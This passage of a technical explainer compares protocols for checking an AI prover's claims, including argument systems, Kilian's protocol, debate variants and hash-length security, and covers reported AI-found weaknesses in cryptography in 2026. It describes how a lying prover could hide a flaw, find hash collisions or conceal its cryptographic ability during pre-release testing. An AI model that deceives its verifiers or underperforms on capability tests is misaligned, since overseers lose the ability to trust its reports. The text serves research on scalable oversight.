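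| Protocol | Sound against | Judgements checked | Rounds | Verifier's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions independent of answers | any prover | 1/ε | D | εℓD + 1/ε + n |
| Questions may depend on answers | any prover | d/ε | dD | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Argument system | limited provers | 1/ε | a constant number | 1/ε + n |
| Rewinding | any prover the verifier can rewind | 1/ε | log of the program's size | 1/ε + n + length of the output |

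So limiting the prover mostly reduces the number of messages and the machine time. In the running example with D = 100, the argument system removes the term εℓD, which is a million, about as large as the number of judgements in the whole task. The number of human judgements hardly changes unless the program has many levels. If people's time is the main constraint, a designer loses little by choosing a protocol that is sound against every prover.

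Rewinding offers nearly all the savings without limiting the prover's computation, but the verifier must control the prover's machine. The verifier must also read the whole program once in advance, though it can reuse that work for other inputs.

Chen and colleagues did not implement their protocols. On large programs in the image-classifier test by Guan and colleagues, the rewound prover took about 60 times as long as running the program directly. The verifier saved time only when the program made more than about seven million queries. In that comparison, each query was a table lookup that took almost no time, so the verifier would save time on much smaller tasks if each query needed a human judgement instead.

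### One query that tests every answer

Chen and colleagues have a protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials. It doesn't need robustness, and the verifier makes a single query.

Suppose a toy oracle squares numbers, and the program asks it for the squares of 2 and 5:

1. The prover finds a polynomial G that runs through the questions. Here G(z) = 3z − 1, since G(1) = 2 and G(2) = 5.
2. It combines G with the oracle to get F(z) = (3z − 1)², which runs through the answers, F(1) = 4 and F(2) = 25.
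3. It commits to G and F with a *polynomial commitment*. This is a short message that fixes a polynomial and lets the prover later prove its value at any point.
4. It uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows two polynomials that match the commitments, and that the program gives the claimed result with the questions from G and the answers from F.
5. The verifier picks a random number, say 10. The prover opens G(10) = 29 and F(10) = 841, and the verifier asks the oracle for the square of 29.

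A prover who wants the second answer to be 26 has to commit to a different polynomial, such as 9z² − 5z, which gives 4 and 26. Its value at z = 10 is 850, so the verifier catches the lie with its query. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at at most two points, and a random choice from a large range will almost certainly avoid them.

For a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, a false F can agree with the correct one at no more than 100 million points. If the verifier chooses at random from 2^128 numbers, it will miss a false F with a probability of about 3 in 10^31. The drawback is that the honest prover may need 100 million oracle queries to construct F. The protocol also assumes that a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, is hard.

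The formal definition needs a small change to fit yes-or-no questions, because it encodes each question as a single number. A non-constant polynomial of degree 100 in one variable equals 0 at no more than 100 points and 1 at no more than 100, so it could answer at most 200 questions with "yes" or "no". The problem disappears if the oracle has a separate variable for each bit of the question, as in Chen and colleagues' example of a database. The prover then commits to one polynomial G for each bit.

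Human judgement also has a low-degree polynomial with one variable per bit of the question, because every yes-or-no function does. Its degree is at most the number of bits. But a person can't evaluate the polynomial at a random point, as the verifier's query requires.

A model trained to imitate the person could reply if it computed such a polynomial. Chen and colleagues describe their protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple model can learn. Having the model reply would mainly help when it is too large or too secret to give to the verifier, because a verifier with its code could use an ordinary argument system.

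### When one answer decides the result

Robustness fails for one of Chen and colleagues' introductory examples, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If the contract has 1,000 passages, one wrong judgement can turn a rejection into an acceptance, so the program tolerates no errors and ε must be smaller than 1/1,000. Every program meets that condition, because it allows no wrong answers, and meeting it doesn't help the verifier. The formula 2/ε gives more than 2,000 checks, when a person could read all 1,000 passages instead.

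An example from Guan and colleagues could have the same weakness. They imagine a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. If only one page contains evidence of an offence, one false judgement about that page changes the report.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust. A developer might rephrase each question or put it to several people and take the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't help the verifier find a single bad passage.

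Suppose 101 people judge each passage of the contract, which makes 101,000 judgements. If all 101 people would reject one bad passage, a lying prover has to falsify 51 judgements to get it accepted, or about one in every 2,000. The verifier would need about 4,000 checks, four times as many as it takes to judge every passage once. Asking more people doesn't change this, because the total number of judgements grows as fast as the number the prover must falsify.

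Redundancy reduces the checking only if a serious flaw shows up in many different judgements. That may be true of a claim supported by dozens of independent studies, but not of a contract with one harmful clause. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and how many others can be made robust by adding redundancy.

### Who writes the program?

The verifier also needs a description of the program whose result it is checking. Someone can write out the instructions for reviewing research on caffeine, but perhaps nobody can list steps that would settle whether a new line of research is promising. Chen and colleagues list such tasks, which people don't know how to do even slowly, as an open problem.

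The prover could write the program itself. But the argument system, like Micali's CS proofs, shows only what the program outputs, so the verifier would then have to judge whether the program answers the right question.

The recursive debate in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires less preparation. The parties agree in advance only on a rule for combining one layer of sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and Alice proposes the sub-claims during the debate. A person still has to confirm that each split makes sense. The paper describes ε-robustness as the special case of its stability condition in which every answer has equal weight. It also says that neither framework includes the other, because Chen and colleagues fix the whole program at the start.

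The argument system's prover also has to run that whole program and record every judgement, so the system can't help when the record is too long to write. Doubly-efficient debate had the same limitation.

### What the judge pays in a debate

For a task whose record the prover can write out, doubly-efficient debate requires much less work from the judge than an argument system does. Debate needs at most one human judgement if people's answers are consistent, and it works even if a single wrong answer would change the result. An argument system needs hundreds of judgements and a robust program, but the verifier doesn't have to rely on Bob to find and report an error.

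*Debate is efficient with your time* measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the question is what a circuit of a million logic gates outputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes 20 bits, and the values of that gate and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

No protocol can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the input. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^k different positions. For an input of a million bits, the judge must therefore read about 20. Even a judge who uses randomness and accepts an error rate of one third must read about 17.

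The paper extends the logarithmic bit count to every problem that debate can decide, by having Alice write out the judge's computation for Bob to inspect. It gives about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is. That is too low for some problems, because the number depends on the size of the judge's computation. If that computation takes a trillion gates, the method needs 43 bits.

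These counts assume debaters with unlimited computation. The paper leaves open what happens when the debaters are limited or the judge has to consult a person. Most of the 23 bits only specify where the judge should look, so they aren't comparable with 23 human judgements.

The number of human judgements needed rises steeply when the debaters can't write out the whole record. Under the rules of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, each debate ends with one human judgement. In the earlier example with five levels, Bob exposes a false claim in one of 1,024 debates on average, so the judge needs about 7,100 debates to be 99.9% sure of catching it. With 99 sub-claims at each split, checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

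A checker needs at least 820 judgements, including any that Bob obtains himself, to be right 90% of the time on arguments this sensitive at every level. This follows from the paper's lower bound for black-box judgement.

Bob only has to check Alice's margin and pick a sub-claim at random by a known formula. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, the judge's own software could do both jobs, so one prover would be enough. The guarantee would hold without a hash function, even if Alice had unlimited computing power. When one false sub-claim can overturn the result, the judge needs a real opponent who can find that sub-claim.

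## Can a designer rely on a problem being too hard for an advanced AI?

An argument system protects the verifier only if the prover can't solve a particular problem, usually finding a hash collision. A designer can make the problem require so much computation that even the most powerful AI couldn't solve it by trial and error. But no choice of parameters rules out an unpublished shortcut, and in 2026 AI systems began to find weaknesses in cryptography that people use.

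### From growth rates to a given machine

Computational soundness rules out cheating by any prover that runs in polynomial time. This guarantee describes what happens as the security parameter λ grows, so it doesn't settle whether a particular data centre can cheat at a particular λ. An attack that takes λ^20 steps runs in polynomial time, so a theorist would call the system broken, but at λ = 256 it needs 2^160 steps, which nobody could carry out. An attack that takes 2^(λ/10) steps runs in exponential time, but at λ = 256 it needs only about 50 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second.

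An AI model that runs on given hardware for a given time performs a limited number of steps. The designer therefore needs a numerical guarantee that a prover taking at most t steps will get a false claim accepted with at most a stated probability. Cryptographers call this *concrete security*.

### How long the hash has to be

In Kilian's protocol, λ is the length of the hash function's output in bits. For an ideal hash function, meaning a random oracle, Chiesa and colleagues give this bound, up to a constant factor in the last term:

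Pr[V accepts a false claim] ≤ (PCP error) + t²/2^λ

The last term is the chance of finding a collision. A prover that computes t hashes can compare about t²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^λ.

In *On the Security of Succinct Arguments from Vector Commitments*, Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues work through an example with a PCP of 2^30 symbols. The designer wants an error of at most 2^−40 against a prover that takes 2^60 steps. If the PCP error is 2^−42 and λ = 162, the collision term is 2^120/2^162 = 2^−42. The total error is then 2^−41, so 162 bits are enough.

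With a real hash function, t²/2^λ is only an assumption. SHA-1, an older standard, has a 160-bit output, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 evaluations. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI found one with about 2^63 by exploiting a mathematical weakness in the function.

The security proof also becomes weaker. A prover can use a random oracle only by querying it, so the proof can recover the string behind the root from the cheating prover's queries. A real hash function runs inside the prover's own program, where the proof has no access to its inputs. The proof therefore has to rewind the prover, and the resulting collision finder runs many times longer than the cheating prover. In the example, Chiesa and colleagues round this factor up to 2^80, so the hash function must resist attacks of 2^140 steps instead of 2^60, which requires 322 bits.

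The table extends their example to other lengths. It shows how many steps a cheating prover can take before the bound on the error exceeds 2^−40, and how much data an honest prover sends if it opens 126 bits of the PCP.

| Hash length | Steps tolerated, ideal hash | Steps tolerated, rewinding proof | Honest prover's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 bits | 2^60 | none | 77 kilobytes |
| 256 bits | 2^107 | 2^27 | 121 kilobytes |
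| 322 bits | 2^140 | 2^60 | 152 kilobytes |
| 512 bits | 2^235 | 2^155 | 242 kilobytes |

For SHA-256, shown in the 256-bit row, the rewinding proof guarantees the target error only against provers that take at most 2^27 steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Stronger provers may still be unable to cheat, since the gap may only reflect a limitation of the proof. Chiesa and colleagues show that narrowing it significantly would also improve the best known analysis of Schnorr's identification scheme, a simpler protocol that cryptographers have studied for decades. They also prove a much better bound under the stronger assumption that the hash function resists attackers whose running time is limited only on average. In practice, designers usually choose the length from the ideal formula.

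In either case, adding two bits to the hash doubles the work a cheating prover must do. Going from 162 bits to 256 multiplies that work by 2^47, about 140 trillion, and makes the honest prover's message 58% longer. The 2^60 steps in the example are not many for an advanced AI, since the largest supercomputers perform about that many arithmetic operations in a second. But a designer with an ideal hash function needs only 80 more bits to allow for 2^100 steps.

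### Who controls the difficulty in a debate?

Debate has no equivalent of the hash length, because the liar, not the designer, chooses the problem that hides the flaw. If better models learn to factor 617-digit numbers, Alice can use a number twice as long with almost no extra work.

The designer controls the debaters' computing budgets, but the debaters are usually copies of the same model with the same budget. Raising the shared budget gives Bob more time to look for flaws and Alice more time to hide them. The designer could also cap the length of arguments so that Bob can check every step. This stops obfuscated arguments but also excludes long honest ones.

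Giving the two sides different budgets is more promising. In a test Irving suggested in the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the judge checks whether the answer changes depending on which debater gets more resources. Suppose Alice searches for an hour and claims that her delivery route is the shortest possible. Bob may need ten hours to find a shorter one if she is wrong, but he loses however much time he has if she is right.

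This test works when extra effort brings steady gains. The test also helps somewhat when the flaw is one wrong step among a million that Bob can check one at a time, because a thousand times more checks give him a thousand times the chance of finding it. Factoring offers no such partial progress. By a common estimate, the best published methods need roughly 2^112 steps to factor a number the length of RSA-2048. If each debater can take 2^60 steps, a thousandfold increase brings Bob to about 2^70, and he still has practically no chance of naming the right interval.

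Alice therefore wins both debates in the factoring example, so the answer doesn't flip, and a judge who trusted the test would become more confident in a false claim. A larger increase might expose her, but the judge doesn't know how large it would have to be. In this example, the budget would have to be about 2^52 (4.5 quadrillion) times the original.

Prover-estimator debate also allows Bob more computation than Alice, but he spends it on estimating probabilities instead of factoring the number.

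### What each protocol assumes

In the 2024 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving hoped that debate protocols could play a role in AI training similar to the one cryptographic protocols play in secure computer systems, with provable guarantees under clear assumptions. The protocols differ widely in what they assume.

| Protocol | What must be too hard for a cheating prover | What else the guarantee needs |
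|---|---|---|
| Brassard and colleagues' factoring-based commitments | factoring a large number during the conversation | a fresh number from the verifier |
| Kilian's protocol | finding a hash collision | random positions chosen after the prover sends the root |
| Micali's CS proofs | making enough attempts to find a faulty proof that passes | a public hash function that behaves like a random oracle |
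| Argument system for robust programs | finding a hash collision | a result that a small share of wrong judgements can't change |
| Argument system with a single polynomial query | solving a lattice problem | an oracle that can answer at points that aren't ordinary questions |
| Rewinding protocol | nothing | a robust result, and complete control of the prover's memory |
| Doubly-efficient debate | nothing | steps that people can judge, and an opponent who runs the whole computation and reports errors |
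| Prover-estimator debate | no specific problem, but the liar's computation is limited | stable arguments, and an opponent trained to estimate well |

A cryptographic discovery can't break the last three protocols, but their other assumptions are less well tested. Researchers have spent decades attacking the main hash functions, while nobody has measured how often important questions have stable arguments. The failures would also differ, since an honest debater without a stable argument loses a reward it deserved, but a prover that can find collisions can get any false claim accepted without the verifier noticing.

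### What AI systems have found

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks produced by Claude Mythos, then an unreleased model. Green (2026) reported in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that one targeted a signature scheme called HAWK. The other improved on earlier attacks against a weakened version of the AES cipher, which has fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher.

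On November 30, Anthropic published results about lattices, the basis of several new US standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. At the sizes now in use, the algorithm would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

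This break is theoretical and does no practical harm at present, but it may weaken the designer's main defence. CIRG explain that if the standards were scaled up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. As an invented example, suppose the best known attack on a system of size n takes 2^100 steps at n = 1,024 and 2^200 at n = 2,048. A new attack that takes 2^((log₂ n)²) steps would still need 2^100 at n = 1,024, but only 2^121 at n = 2,048.

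This result affects the argument system with a single polynomial query only if the system uses structured lattices and the prover has a large quantum computer. Kilian's protocol is also linked to lattices, because if Learning with Errors is hard, then hash functions that are safe against quantum provers exist. The standard form of Learning with Errors uses unstructured lattices. Anthropic reported no better attack on the main systems built on unstructured lattices, and CIRG found that some of its other results strengthen the theoretical foundations of those systems.

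A separate set of discoveries remains secret. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. In a joint statement published by the NSA, the agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. According to a news report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

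Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

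NIST (2026) also expressed confidence in these standards, but its statement refers to the results Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, takes these to be the published lattice work. If so, the public assurance that the secret findings leave the new standards intact comes mainly from the companies that made those findings.

As of December 6, neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) adds that they had not disclosed whether the findings break the mathematical assumptions or only weaken them. Soghoian collects the unconfirmed clues. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he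 considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", though cryptographers use that word more broadly than other people do.

### Are hash functions safer?

No hash function appears in these reports, which is slightly encouraging for Kilian's protocol. One of the unaffected post-quantum standards is a signature scheme built from hash functions. But its designers avoided relying on collision resistance, which Kilian's protocol needs, so the scheme's safety is only indirect evidence that the protocol is safe.

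The choice of hash function also matters. Chiesa and colleagues mention the Pedersen hash, whose algebraic structure can make some proof systems faster. It is collision-resistant only if a certain problem, often posed on an elliptic curve, is hard. If the rumours about such curves are right, a version of Kilian's protocol that used a Pedersen hash on one of them could be at risk, but a version that used SHA-256 would not be.

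In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) argues that hash-based cryptography is more resistant to AI because it contains fewer patterns than structured lattices. He co-invented STARKs, a family of hash-based proof systems, and runs a company that builds on them. His argument is plausible, and the lattice attack did exploit algebraic structure. However, AES, like hash functions, works mainly by repeated scrambling, and Claude Mythos improved an attack on a reduced version of it. AI can therefore make progress against this kind of design too, though there is no public sign of a threat to the full versions.

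*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) recommends choosing sizes that can withstand improvements in AI codebreaking. Goldwasser co-invented interactive proofs and co-founded an encryption company. Larger sizes help against attacks whose running time still grows exponentially with size. CIRG encourage combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, in case one method fails completely.

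A designer of an argument system can do the same with hash functions by computing two unrelated ones and concatenating their outputs. To cheat, the prover would need a single pair of inputs that collides under both. The combination is at least as collision-resistant as the stronger function, but the openings roughly double in size if the two outputs are the same length.

### An assumption needed only while the protocol runs

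Encryption often has to protect a message for decades. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. In an interactive argument, the prover has to cheat before the conversation ends. If nobody could find collisions at the time, a method discovered ten years later doesn't undermine what the verifier learned. A written CS proof is less durable, because someone who reads it after such a discovery can trust it only if they know it was written earlier.

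The deadline is a fairly small advantage against trial and error. Ten years is about 2^22 times as long as one minute, and a designer can make up for that factor by making the hash 44 bits longer. Suppose a prover can compute 10^18 hashes a second and has one minute to answer. It can then compute about 2^66 hashes, whereas a 256-bit ideal hash would keep the error within the target for up to 2^107. A shortcut would therefore have to speed up the search by about 2^41, or two trillion times, before the error exceeded the target. The shortcut for SHA-1 sped up the search by about 2^17.

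The deadline is much less useful if the prover is the strongest AI system available. The collision depends on the verifier's fresh key, so the prover must find it during the conversation, but the prover may long before have discovered a method for finding collisions that works for any key. The verifier therefore has to assume that the prover doesn't already know such a method, and published research is poor evidence about a prover that is better at mathematics than the people who publish.

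The December findings show that this can happen. In their joint statement, the companies said the weaknesses "have always existed". Unreleased models helped find them while outside experts still trusted the affected systems, and so far only a small group knows which systems those are. No one has reported that a model used this knowledge to cheat. But if an argument system had relied on the same mathematics, its verifier would have had no public warning.

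Developers can test a model for this knowledge before they use it as a prover. Anthropic and OpenAI already test what their models can do in cryptography before release. A model that intended to cheat could hide its ability in such a test, so a developer would also want other models of similar strength to attack the hash function. Even if those attacks failed, the developer would know only that those models had not found a shortcut.

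A developer that runs the prover on its own machines can use the rewinding protocol, which doesn't depend on collisions being hard to find.
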